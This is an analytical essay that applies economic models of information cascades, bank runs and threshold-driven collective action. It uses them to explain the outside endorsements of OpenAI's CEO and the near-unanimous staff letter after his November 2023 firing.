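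If Bob follows his own signal instead of tossing a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, he is just as likely to be right, and people who come later can learn more from his choice. When everyone does this, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade rises from 75 to about 84 percent. Real groups may therefore fall into cascades later than the simplest model predicts, and be right more often when they do. But the review cites a field experiment in which even professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices over their own signals.

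These experiments also show how hard it is to recognize a cascade from outside. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) separated people who had stopped using their own evidence from people who were still using it but happened to agree. This required measuring participants' beliefs as well as their choices, whereas researchers studying a real crisis can usually observe only the choices.

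### Altman's public supporters in the first 48 hours

OpenAI's directors were the best-informed people to take a position on Altman, and they took it first. In the fashion-leader version of the model, everyone else would have followed them in rejecting him.

The technology industry's first reaction was fairly close to that. According to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, someone posted "Sam is out" in a private WhatsApp group of more than 100 Silicon Valley chief executives. The members immediately asked what Altman had done. The question implies he had done something, so they seem to have given the directors some credit at that point.

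The best-known public posts took a different line within hours.

| Date | Who | What they posted | Known contact with Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Brian Chesky | Altman is "one of the best founders of his generation" | Knew him since 2009; spoke to him that day |
| Friday | Eric Schmidt | Altman is "a hero of mine" | None reported that day |
| Late Friday | Ron Conway | The firing is a "Board coup" and "irresponsible" | Altman phoned him with the news |
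| 18 November | Chesky again | Altman and Brockman "have my full support" | Had spoken to both men |

*Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) quoted Chesky's first post and Schmidt's post without giving times, so it isn't clear which came first. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) placed Conway's post late on Friday. The Hans India gives the date of Chesky's second post, in which he added that the OpenAI team "deserve better," and Newsio (2023) reported that Chesky had talked to Altman and Brockman.

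A reader who took all three men's Friday posts as criticism of the board would have misread two of them. Only Conway said that the directors had been wrong. Schmidt wrote that he couldn't wait to see what Altman did next, which suggests that he took the firing as final. Chesky's first post praised Altman's career and did not mention the board.

None of the three is known to have had evidence about the charge that Altman had not been candid with his directors. Chesky tried to get some by questioning Altman at length on Friday about why the board had acted, but Altman replied that he was as uncertain as everyone else, according to the New York Times. NDTV reported that Chesky called Nadella after establishing that the matter was not criminal. Nadella had asked D'Angelo whether there was anything nefarious behind the firing, and D'Angelo had said no. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who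 sat on Microsoft's board, also made calls to find out whether embezzlement or sexual harassment was involved, and has since said that he found nothing.

These were sensible inquiries, and they gave Altman's friends a real reason to support him. But they all concerned crime or gross misconduct, which the board had not alleged. The friends' agreement was good evidence that Altman was not a criminal but hardly any evidence about his candor, because several people could each have ruled out embezzlement without learning whether he had misled his directors.

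The clearest proof of copying would be a private message in which one of these men doubted Altman, followed by a public endorsement he made because others had already spoken. No such message has come to light. Without one, a researcher could look for people who had no contact with Altman and took his side only after seeing several endorsements, and compare them with similar people who had seen none. Cascades are also fragile, so if the endorsements were a cascade, a credible fact against Altman should have made at least some of the later endorsers reconsider.

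Geoffrey Irving publicly accused Altman of lying that week, which was something like a test of whether support for Altman was fragile. The accusation had little visible effect, which counts somewhat against a cascade. But many of Altman's supporters may not have seen it, and those who did may have thought one former colleague's complaint was weaker evidence than their own experience.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Conway, Bloomberg writer Ashlee Vance and TED head Chris Anderson all compared the firing to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. One may have taken the comparison from another, but Jobs's removal is the most famous firing in Silicon Valley's history, and anyone in the industry could have thought of it. People can also borrow a comparison without adopting the judgment behind it. Anderson went on to ask in his post, "Who has the real story?", as quoted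 by Lokmat Times.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch listed the conditions they looked for when choosing real examples of cascades, and the endorsements meet them poorly. One condition is that people learn from one another's actions and not by talking, but the chief executives had a group chat and one another's phone numbers. Another is that nobody gains by agreeing or suffers by dissenting. Altman, however, had run Y Combinator, the start-up program that backed Airbnb, and by his own estimate has invested in about 400 companies, so founders risked little by praising him and could have lost a useful friend by criticizing him. They also had an interest in making it harder for boards to fire founders.

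Chesky and Conway were not neutral observers. When Altman considered starting a new company, both urged him to reconsider, and Chesky told him, "You should be willing to fight back at least a little more." In *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI*, Rogelberg (2025) reported that Altman later credited the two with working "around the clock" and keeping him from making several mistakes. They had their own reasons to support him and didn't need to infer anything from other people's posts. Both had also heard about the firing from Altman himself, so their endorsements partly rested on the same source.

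Silence can also make support look more widespread than it is. In the model, everyone has to choose, and everyone's choice is visible. On X, an executive who distrusted Altman could say nothing or make a joke, and VentureBeat noted on Friday that many users were joking while others praised him. If 20 chief executives had doubts and kept them private, a reader would have seen the same handful of admiring posts. Nadella's statement that day supported Murati and the team, which showed that not everyone who mattered had sided with Altman yet.

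On this evidence, the early endorsements look more like loyalty than an information cascade. Copying was more likely among their readers. A founder who had never met Altman, or a recent hire at OpenAI, had little private evidence to weigh against Schmidt's or Conway's opinion and could reasonably have deferred to it. Few of those readers left a record of what they thought beforehand, so nobody can say how many deferred.

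Schmidt later read the employees' revolt as a judgment of the CEO, the kind of inference that cascades make unreliable. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO likens OpenAI's Sam Altman to Apple's Steve Jobs* quotes him as asking, "How much more feedback do you need in your 360 about the CEO?" A "360" is a performance review that collects opinions from everyone who works with a person, usually separately and in confidence, but OpenAI's employees signed a document that showed them who had already signed.

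## Bank runs and the threat of staff leaving together

An OpenAI employee who feared being left behind had good reason to follow Altman to Microsoft even if she thought the board was right about him. She had to guess what her colleagues would do, a problem economists have studied mainly in banks.

### How a sound bank can fail

Banks make long-term loans with deposits that people can withdraw at any time. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this arrangement can bring down a bank even if all its loans are good.

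Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank lends out the $10,000. The loans double in value if the bank holds them for two years, but return only the original sum if it calls them in after one. The bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws after a year and divides what remains after two years among those who waited. Everyone knows the loans are safe. Twenty-five people turn out to need their money early.

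If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $2,750. The other $7,250 doubles to $14,500, and each of the 75 who waited gets about $193, so anyone who can wait should.

Now suppose each depositor expects all the others to withdraw. The bank calls in its loans and has $10,000, enough to pay 90 people in full and give the next one $100. The last nine in line get nothing, as would anyone who stayed at home, so everyone is right to join the line. The tipping point is 82 withdrawals. If 81 people withdraw, those who wait get about $115 each, but if 82 do, they get about $109, less than they could have had by withdrawing.

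Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody gains by acting differently as long as the others do what she expects. Diamond and Dybvig thought almost anything everyone can see might tip depositors from one to the other, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots.

They also studied two defenses. A bank can announce that it will stop paying after a certain number of withdrawals. If the bank in the example stopped after 25, a patient depositor would know that $7,250 would stay invested whatever the others did, so she would have no reason to run. This works less well when the bank can't predict how many people will really need their money, because some of them will be unable to withdraw it. The other defense is government deposit insurance. Depositors who believe the promise don't run, so in the simplest version of the model the government never has to pay. The number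 of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after the article appeared, and the Cato Institute gives the article some of the credit in an essay critical of the model.

A reliable public fact can stop an information cascade, but not a run of this kind. The depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model already know that the bank's loans are good, so telling them again would not stop the run.

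Real runs often combine the two. In *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner mention earlier models in which uninformed depositors see a line outside a bank and infer that the bank is in trouble.

The Toyokawa Shinkin Bank, a small cooperative bank in Japan, suffered a run in 1973 although it was healthy. *Essential Countermeasures for Bank Runs* (Nagaoka and Takemura, 2009) describes how a joke some high school girls made about the bank turned into a rumor that it was badly managed. The run began five days later. Customers at one branch withdrew 490 million yen in 1,650 transactions. Police later traced the rumor from person to person. The run ended when the heads of the regional finance bureau and the central bank's Nagoya branch jointly vouched for the bank.

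Depositors in the Toyokawa bank run had heard that the bank was in trouble, and many probably believed it, although the run is often cited as a pure panic. The officials' guarantee doesn't show whether this belief or the fear of other depositors' withdrawals drove the run, because it addressed both. Officials said the bank was sound, which would break a cascade, and the guarantee came partly from the institution that could lend the bank cash, which would calm people who feared only that others would withdraw.

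Thirty years later a woman in her twenties sent an e-mail claiming that the Bank of Saga would fail on 26 December 2003. By the evening of the 25th about 200 people were lining up at its cash machines, and others joined because they saw the line. Customers withdrew 19 billion yen more than on the same day a year earlier. The people who joined late may have thought those ahead of them knew something, or may have worried that the machines would run out of cash.

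### How real weakness sets off a panic

Diamond and Dybvig's model can't predict whether a run will happen, because both outcomes are always possible. Later economists narrowed the possible outcomes by dropping the assumption that everyone has the same information. In the resulting models, called global games, each person has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the underlying situation.

Morris and Shin (2000) begin *Global Games* with an example from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, while not investing pays nothing. If both know that θ is 0.4, two outcomes are stable. Either both invest and gain 0.4 each, or neither invests.

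Now suppose each person sees θ with a small random error. Someone whose estimate is below 0 won't invest whatever the other does. Someone whose estimate is slightly above 0 knows there is a good chance that the other's is below 0, so she won't invest either. The same reasoning then applies to someone with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upward. Similar reasoning works downward from 1, above which investing is profitable even if the other person stays out. The two chains of reasoning meet at 0.5. If θ is 0.4 and the errors are small, almost certainly neither person invests, although both would have gained if they both had.

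Goldstein and Pauzner applied this approach to banks. In their model, depositors run if the bank's prospects fall below a critical level and otherwise stay. A run just below that level is still a panic, because most of those who withdraw would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay. The bank's weakness matters mainly because each depositor can infer from it what the others are likely to be thinking. Goldstein and Pauzner also found that a run becomes more likely as the bank promises more to people who withdraw early.

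Artavanis and colleagues (2019) studied withdrawals from a large Greek bank and attributed two-thirds of them to the bank's worsening condition and the rest to changed expectations of what other depositors would do.

Morris and Shin used the same reasoning to explain why markets seem to overreact to public announcements. Someone who reads an announcement learns both what it says and that everyone else has read it. If she cares what the others will do, the second fact may matter more. The prediction of a single outcome holds only when people's private information is precise enough compared with public information. Most of OpenAI's staff had little private information about the dispute or the company's chances of surviving it, and they all read the same posts and articles. Their situation may have been closer to Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which either outcome was possible.

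### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, was a weak bank that also suffered a panic. According to the *Key Takeaways* from the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, SVB grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021 and relied heavily on uninsured deposits. It had removed its protection against rising interest rates and failed its own tests of whether it could find enough cash in an emergency. The Federal Reserve also blamed itself, since its supervisors had rated the bank's liquidity "strong" through 2021.

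On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday.

Customers withdrew $42 billion from SVB on Thursday, according to the California regulator's own report, which JD Supra summarizes. That agrees with the Federal Reserve's figure of "over $40 billion" and was a record by a wide margin. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $16.7 billion over ten days. The $100 billion often quoted for Friday was the amount SVB's management expected customers to withdraw that day, but the regulator closed the bank before they could take that much out.

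SVB's announcement was much more specific than the OpenAI board's, and it still started a run. It gave customers a reason to worry about the bank and, because it was public, to worry that other customers would withdraw their money. A detailed statement from OpenAI's directors could have had a similar effect on staff if it had made the company look weaker.

### Who runs and who stays

The most detailed account of who ran is *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (2026), a study from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits. Karyen Chu, Nick Frazier and colleagues used records of individual transactions at SVB, Signature and First Republic, which all failed in spring 2023. Banking Dive reported that customers with no more than $250,000, the insured limit, generally did not run before the failures. The largest depositors were the most likely to run. At SVB, these customers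 had at least $49 million each and together held 39 percent of all deposits, and 74 percent of them ran.

Insurance doesn't explain all of this. According to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*, the largest depositors were the most likely to leave even after the researchers accounted for insurance coverage. A company with $50 million at stake presumably has a finance director who watches the news and can move the money in minutes. Withdrawals also continued after the government promised to cover every deposit at SVB and Signature, as Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* noted. The guarantee may still have prevented a larger outflow.

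Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri (2012), in *Understanding Bank Runs*, studied a run on a solvent bank in India that began after another bank in the area failed. Uninsured depositors were the most likely to run, and people were more likely to run if others in their social network had. Long-time customers and those who had also borrowed from the bank were more likely to stay. Most of the depositors who ran did not return to the bank.

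If employees resemble depositors, those with the most to lose and the best offers elsewhere should leave a troubled lab first, along with their friends, and long service should hold some of the others back. The resignations of Pachocki and a few other researchers on Friday night fit the prediction about who leaves first. The staff letter doesn't fit the prediction about long service, since nearly everyone signed it regardless of how long they had worked there, although signing a threat to leave is easier than resigning.

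A bank can also replace some of the money it loses. Martin, Puri and Ufier found that as one failing bank lost uninsured deposits, it raised its interest rates and attracted enough new insured deposits to offset most of the loss. An AI lab could not have replaced several hundred researchers in a weekend, however much it offered to pay.

### Twitter attention and withdrawals

Patrick McHenry, who chaired the US House Financial Services Committee, called SVB's collapse "the first Twitter fueled bank run." *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, by Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), is the best-known test of this idea. They measured how much people had tweeted about each US bank before the run and compared the banks' losses during it. They used earlier tweets because people tweet about banks in trouble, so tweets sent during the run could have been a result of a bank's losses.

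Banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. Exposure mattered more at banks that already had the standard weaknesses, and those banks also lost more deposits that quarter. In hourly data, heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted further falls in a bank's share price. The amount of attention a bank received amplified the risk, especially when users retweeted posts widely, but the tone of the tweets did not. This fits the theory of runs, because a depositor who sees thousands of people discussing her bank learns that they may be about to withdraw, even if half of them are defending it.

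The size of the effect is uncertain. The June 2023 version of *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, by Cookson and colleagues, put the gap at 6.6 points, and Tzur-Ilan (2023) gave the same figure when she discussed the paper at a Dallas Fed workshop that December. The August 2025 revision cut it by about a third. The main result also concerns share prices, which can fall without anyone withdrawing money. Twitter users also don't choose which banks to discuss at random. A bank they often discuss may have customers who are younger, better connected or more involved in technology, and such customers might have run just as fast using telephones instead of Twitter.

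*Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) addresses some of these objections by looking at deposits from 2009 to 2022, before SVB failed. It measures how strongly customers reacted when a bank's profits fell. For "non-core" deposits, which are mostly large uninsured deposits and money placed through brokers, the reaction was 74 percent stronger at the third of banks with the most tweets than at the third with the fewest. There was no such difference for core deposits, which are mostly insured or in everyday accounts.

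Their best evidence that tweets were a cause comes from November 2017, when Twitter doubled its length limit to 280 characters for reasons unrelated to the banks. Banks that had drawn little discussion then got about 38 percent more tweets, and their non-core depositors reacted more than twice as strongly to bad results. A longer character limit seems a small cause for such a large effect, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

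The two papers differ on tone. Gam and colleagues found that negative sentiment did make withdrawals worse, although attention had more than three times the effect. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) also found that tweets about SVB and Signature turned significantly more negative before their runs. Neither Gam's team nor Cookson's observed what depositors believed about one another, so fear of what other depositors would do is an inference from the pattern of withdrawals.

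Nobody has published a similar study of employees. If the results apply to them, the number of hearts under Altman's post would have mattered more to an undecided employee than what her colleagues wrote beside the hearts.

### A run on a laboratory

Diamond and Dybvig pointed out that their argument applies beyond banks. A company that depends on short-term loans can fail if each lender refuses to renew because she expects the others to refuse. A company that depends on its researchers is vulnerable to a similar problem.

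Suppose a researcher values her job at 10 if the lab survives, counting her salary, her work and her shares. If the lab collapses while she is still there, she ends up with 2. If she leaves now, she gets 6. (The numbers are invented.) When she puts the chance of collapse at *q*, staying is worth

10(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 10 − 8*q*.

An employee's expected payoff from staying falls below the 6 she gets by leaving once *q*, her estimate of the probability that the lab collapses, passes one half. Whether it collapses depends on how many of her colleagues make the same calculation. Each gets 10 if they all stay and 6 if they all leave, and when they all leave, none of them could have done better by staying alone.

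She might estimate *q* using a result from Morris and Shin. They showed that in many games of this type, people act as if every share of others leaving, from 0 to 100 percent, were equally likely. If the lab can survive losing up to 60 percent of its staff, the chance of collapse under that belief is 40 percent, and staying is worth 10 − 3.2 = 6.8. She stays, and so do colleagues who reason as she does.

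Now another company offers to hire everyone on good terms, which raises the value of leaving from 6 to 8. Staying is still worth 6.8, so she leaves. The lab is as strong as before and she has learned nothing new about its chief executive.

| Value of leaving | She leaves if she puts the chance of collapse above | Share of staff the lab must be able to lose for her to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no job lined up) | 87.5% | 12.5% |
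| 6 (an ordinary offer) | 50% | 50% |
| 8 (an offer to the whole team) | 25% | 75% |

The last column covers the case where she has no idea what the others will do. Few research labs could survive losing three-quarters of their staff, so a good enough offer to everyone can put almost any lab at risk. This is Goldstein and Pauzner's result about early withdrawals applied to labs, except that a bank sets the payment itself, while a rival or a partner can set it for a lab's staff.

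### What Microsoft's offer changed

Until Sunday night, an OpenAI employee who resigned could easily have found another job, but probably not one that made up for the shares she would lose. This began to change when Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new team at Microsoft. The staff letter stated that Microsoft had assured the signers of positions for all OpenAI employees. Nadella later testified that Microsoft expected this to cost $25 billion, which is more than $30 million for each of the 750 or so people who signed. The amounts would have differed greatly between a senior researcher and a recent hire, but the average suggests that the offer would have come close to replacing what they stood to lose.

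The offer also became more valuable to each employee as more colleagues accepted it. By contrast, cash withdrawn from a bank has the same value however many others withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner note that the incentive to run is strongest when the bank is just about to fail, and weaker when everyone runs, because the line is then too long to be worth joining. A job at Microsoft would have been lonely for one OpenAI engineer, but much more attractive with 700 others there and Altman in charge. Staff who expected everyone to leave therefore had two reasons to leave, because OpenAI would be worse and Microsoft would be better.

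The offer only had this effect if people believed it. Suppose the researcher in the example thought there was an even chance that Microsoft would deliver the full 8, and otherwise expected something worth 4. Leaving would then be worth 6, and she would be in the same position as before the offer. Employees had reason to doubt it, because the new subsidiary barely existed and no one had seen a contract. But Microsoft could afford to pay, and Nadella had announced the offer publicly, so backing out would have embarrassed him.

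Microsoft never had to hire the team, so its offer resembled deposit insurance, which in Diamond and Dybvig's model also costs nothing as long as people believe in it. Unlike deposit insurance, though, the offer made it safe to leave rather than to stay. It made the researchers less likely to go to a competitor, which was Nadella's main worry. Whether or not he intended it, the offer gave the staff a threat that the directors had to take seriously.

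### Where the comparison breaks down

Depositors want their money back and mostly don't care who runs the bank. OpenAI's employees wanted the directors to resign, and the directors could end the threat by agreeing. The standard models of runs leave out this kind of bargaining, in which the value of leaving also matters because it determines whether a threat to leave is credible. If staying under the existing board is worth 6.8 to an employee, her threat is a bluff when leaving is worth 6 but credible when leaving is worth 8, and the directors could notice the difference before anyone left.

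Employees can also talk to one another. The depositors in the example would all be better off if they could meet and make a binding promise to wait. OpenAI's staff worked together and shared chat channels, so in principle they could have agreed to stay. Some of what looks like a run may have been ordinary collective action, in which people coordinate to get an outcome they all want. But many of SVB's customers knew one another too, and their conversations seem to have sped up the withdrawals.

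Staff at a lab have less reason to hurry than depositors in a bank run. A bank pays people in the order they arrive, so a depositor who comes an hour late can lose everything. Microsoft had offered jobs to the whole staff, so an engineer who waited until Thursday could expect roughly the same terms as one who resigned on Monday. The letter let staff use that time to see how many others would leave before they had to resign themselves, since signing it committed them to very little. The next section covers how the signatures built up.

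Departures from a lab are also easier to undo than a bank run. Loans that a bank has called in are gone, and most of the depositors who ran from the Indian bank never came back. Brockman and Pachocki both resigned from OpenAI on Friday night and returned once the board gave in.

Employees have less protection than depositors because nobody insures their unvested shares, and no government agency backs a lab the way the US government backed SVB's uninsured customers in March 2023. A lab can promise to pay its staff even if it collapses, but the money has to come from its own funds, which are worth least in a collapse. The most believable guarantee comes from an outside company with plenty of cash. In November 2023 that company was Microsoft, which was offering to pay employees who left OpenAI.

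## How the staff letter came to be signed by almost everyone

Microsoft's offer made it much safer for OpenAI's employees to threaten to leave, but only if they did it together. If only twenty had signed the letter against the board, they would have been seen as troublemakers. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday 20 November. This 97 percent majority does not prove that the staff agreed with one another, because a group can reach that level while its members disagree a good deal, and a nearly identical group can stop after one signature.

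### How one person can change the outcome

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices such as joining a riot or a strike, which are riskier for people who act alone. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A threshold reflects everything someone stands to gain or lose, so two people with the same threshold may want different things. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure, for example, to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

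Granovetter described 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one person, because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals for the large riot and a lone troublemaker for the small one, although 99 of the 100 people were the same.

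Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* has acted so far, the share that has acted after the next round is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter tried this with 100 potential rioters whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above 12.2, nearly all 100 do, even though the average threshold is still 25.

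In Granovetter's model, people can also give more weight to their friends' choices. Suppose an engineer will sign a petition once half of her 100 colleagues have, and 48 have signed. Twenty of the 100 are her friends, and 15 of those friends have signed. If she counts each friend twice, she gets 63 signatures out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so she signs.

The outcome in a real crowd probably depends less on exactly who is in it than it did in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behavior reduces this dependence. If people sometimes act before their threshold is reached, one of them may well fill the gap that stopped the riot. So the OpenAI letter is unlikely to have depended on any one ordinary engineer, though it could have depended on someone whom hundreds of others were watching.

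### Hidden opinions and public signals

People's thresholds are hard to observe, partly because people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when someone publicly states a preference she doesn't hold because revealing her real one would hurt her in some way. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Four months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. They hadn't known how many others shared their discontent.

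Preference falsification can also inflate a petition. Suppose a company has 100 employees and its board fires the chief executive. Thirty employees want him back and will sign regardless of what others do. Forty are indifferent and will sign once 25 people have. Another 27 are glad he has gone but don't want to stand out, so they will sign once 60 people have. Three will never sign. The count rises from 30 to 70 to 97, although only 30 people wanted him back. If six of those 30 had been indifferent instead, the petition would have stopped at 24.

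The game theorist Michael Chwe studied what people need to know about one another before they can act together. Suppose four engineers, Eve, Frank, Grace and Hugo, sit around a table in that order, and each will sign the letter only if at least two others do. Each knows whether the two people on either side are willing, but nothing about the person opposite. Eve knows that Frank and Hugo are willing. But she doesn't know about Grace, who may have told Frank that she is against the letter. Frank would then know of only one willing colleague, Eve, and wouldn't sign. So Eve can't count on Frank, or on Hugo for the same reason, and she doesn't sign. The others reason the same way, so nobody signs even though all four are willing.

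If Eve, Frank and Hugo had shared a group chat, each would have known that all three were willing to sign and that the others knew this too, so they could have signed at the same time. In Chwe's model, this common knowledge lets a group act without anyone going first, as Granovetter's model requires someone to do.

### Hearts, a slogan and 500 signatures before breakfast

OpenAI's employees had been building that common knowledge since Saturday, when they began reposting Altman with hearts. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, called it "the night of a hundred hearts" but wrote that most of the staff took part, and Field also puts the number in the hundreds. An employee could see her colleagues' names on X and knew they could see hers.

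Many employees also posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." It works as a threat, since it implies that the directors would be left with an empty company. It also doesn't mention Altman, so people who doubted him but were angry with the board could post it comfortably. Because the wording was identical, it was easy to notice who had posted it and who hadn't.

Posting a heart or a slogan was easy and committed nobody to resign. Signing the letter was a bigger commitment, but not by much. The signers told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI," as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, but wrote only that they "may choose to" leave. They wanted the whole board to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. Mobile World Live adds that they asked for two independent directors,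 Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and former OpenAI director.

*The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023), time-stamped 8:39 on Monday morning in San Francisco, reported more than 500 signatures. By mid-afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff had signed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Final totals differ. On Tuesday Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725," other counts from that week were 738 and 745, and Field gives more than 750. People were still signing while reporters were publishing, which probably explains most of the difference. These totals range from 94 to about 97 percent of the staff, so the difference hardly matters.

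The speed of signing is more informative than the total. The signers complained about Shear's appointment and mentioned the new Microsoft subsidiary, so nobody could have signed the final text before late Sunday night. If Shontell's time stamp is right, about two-thirds of the company signed overnight. That would be surprising if most employees had been waiting to see how many others would sign. More likely, the hearts had already met most people's thresholds for signing. The later growth is harder to interpret, because some of the 240 or so people who signed after 8:39 may have been asleep.

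The letter was not entirely spontaneous. Altman was already asking Murati on Sunday evening whether to send it, so some version existed before Microsoft's announcement, and Altman, whom the letter was meant to bring back, apparently had a say in its timing. Shontell also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it, though she named neither the firm nor her source. Employees could still have signed it sincerely, but the investors' help, if they gave it, would have solved the problem that the four engineers at the table cannot solve, by giving everyone one text to sign at one time.

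### Murati and Sutskever

Murati signed first, though she had more reason than most to hesitate. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management, apparently for Altman himself. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn," and that she didn't want to learn of his concerns from others. The next year, Sutskever used material from her in his memo to the directors. In her deposition she stood by her criticisms but described them as "completely management related." That makes her signature less contradictory, since people often complain about a boss without wanting him fired. But her complaints went beyond management style, because she also testified that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* (2026).

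Toner said Murati was waiting on the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind." In Toner's account, Murati wanted to see whether the staff would accept the board's decision while the staff were watching her, which is a threshold problem. Toner also testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing.

It may be fair to call Murati "passive" on Friday, but on Sunday she was trying to rehire Altman. The signers wrote that the directors had acted "against the best interests of the company" by replacing her. They presumably hadn't heard that she was, by Toner's account, reluctant to stay on.

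Murati's explanation was that OpenAI risked collapse. Her messages from that Monday support this, since she was pleading with Nadella for a public statement that would stop researchers from going to competitors. They don't show whether she would have backed the board if the staff had stayed calm. She could have feared for both the company and her own position in it.

Sutskever's signature was even stranger, because the signers demanded that every director resign, and he was one. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him to change sides. He also publicly announced his regret on Monday, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Fortune reported that he gave much the same reason as Murati at the 2026 trial, saying he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

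An employee who saw Sutskever's and Murati's names on the letter could reasonably have decided that the board's case was weak. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and now wanted the decision reversed, and the directors had chosen Murati to run the company. But both apparently signed because of what was happening to OpenAI, not because they had changed their minds about Altman, and their colleagues had no way to tell which reason it was.

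The senior executives' signatures also changed the risks. Before Murati signed, an employee might have worried that signing would offend the company's leadership. Once the most senior executives were on the list, an employee who didn't sign had a decision to explain.

### Why people signed

Many employees probably did want Altman back. Pachocki and a few other researchers resigned on Friday night, before there was a crowd to follow or an offer from Microsoft. Anger at the directors was more widespread, extending even to people who refused to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had not signed "despite pressure to do so." Yet by Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign because it had lost too much of the employees' trust. He objected that his colleagues weren't calling for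 an independent board. They had suggested two independent directors, but a board needs more than two to be independent of its chief executive.

Aschenbrenner said the two most senior people who didn't sign were "Andrej and Jan," meaning Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led the safety team with Sutskever. Leike did say publicly that the board should resign.

Employees also had a pending share sale to consider. Shontell wrote that it was due to close at the beginning of December, that no money had yet changed hands, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Nobody has published a comparison of who signed, and when, with how many shares each person held, so it is impossible to say how many people signed because of the money. Aschenbrenner's case is at least consistent with the idea that money mattered. When OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, he turned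 down close to $1 million in shares rather than accept its exit terms, so he was less moved by money than most people would be.

The best direct evidence about motives concerns fear that OpenAI would collapse. The letter threatened that its signers would join Microsoft, but Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury that she signed only because she feared that if Altman did not return, employees would end up there. She believed Microsoft would care even less about safety. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quotes her as saying that Altman's return seemed "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate."

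Campbell was a witness for Musk and had left OpenAI over safety, so in 2026 she had a reason to play down any enthusiasm she once felt for Altman. But Murati and Sutskever gave similar explanations, and all three make sense given what employees were hearing that weekend. Gizmodo reported that Toner said in 2024 that staff had faced a choice between Altman's return and OpenAI's destruction. She thought this was a false choice, but each signature made it less false, because the board couldn't have kept the company going after losing 700 people. Employees who signed to prevent a collapse were also making one more likely if the directors refused their demands.

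Toner also said employees were "really afraid" to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Even without fear of retaliation, the letter would have put some pressure on employees to sign, because signers gave their names and anyone with a staff directory could work out who was missing. Holdouts became more conspicuous as their number fell from about 265, when about 505 people had signed, to 23 by Monday night.

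There are signs that this mattered for some of the safety researchers. Nine of the people who wrote a 2023 OpenAI paper on explaining the inner workings of language models were still at the company. When the letter had about 505 signatures, two of the nine had signed, compared with the six expected from the company-wide rate. At about 702 signatures, five had signed, compared with an expected eight. Nine people are too few to prove anything, and some may have been slow to see the letter. But one would expect this pattern if safety researchers had higher thresholds for signing than their colleagues and some gave way as the number of holdouts shrank.

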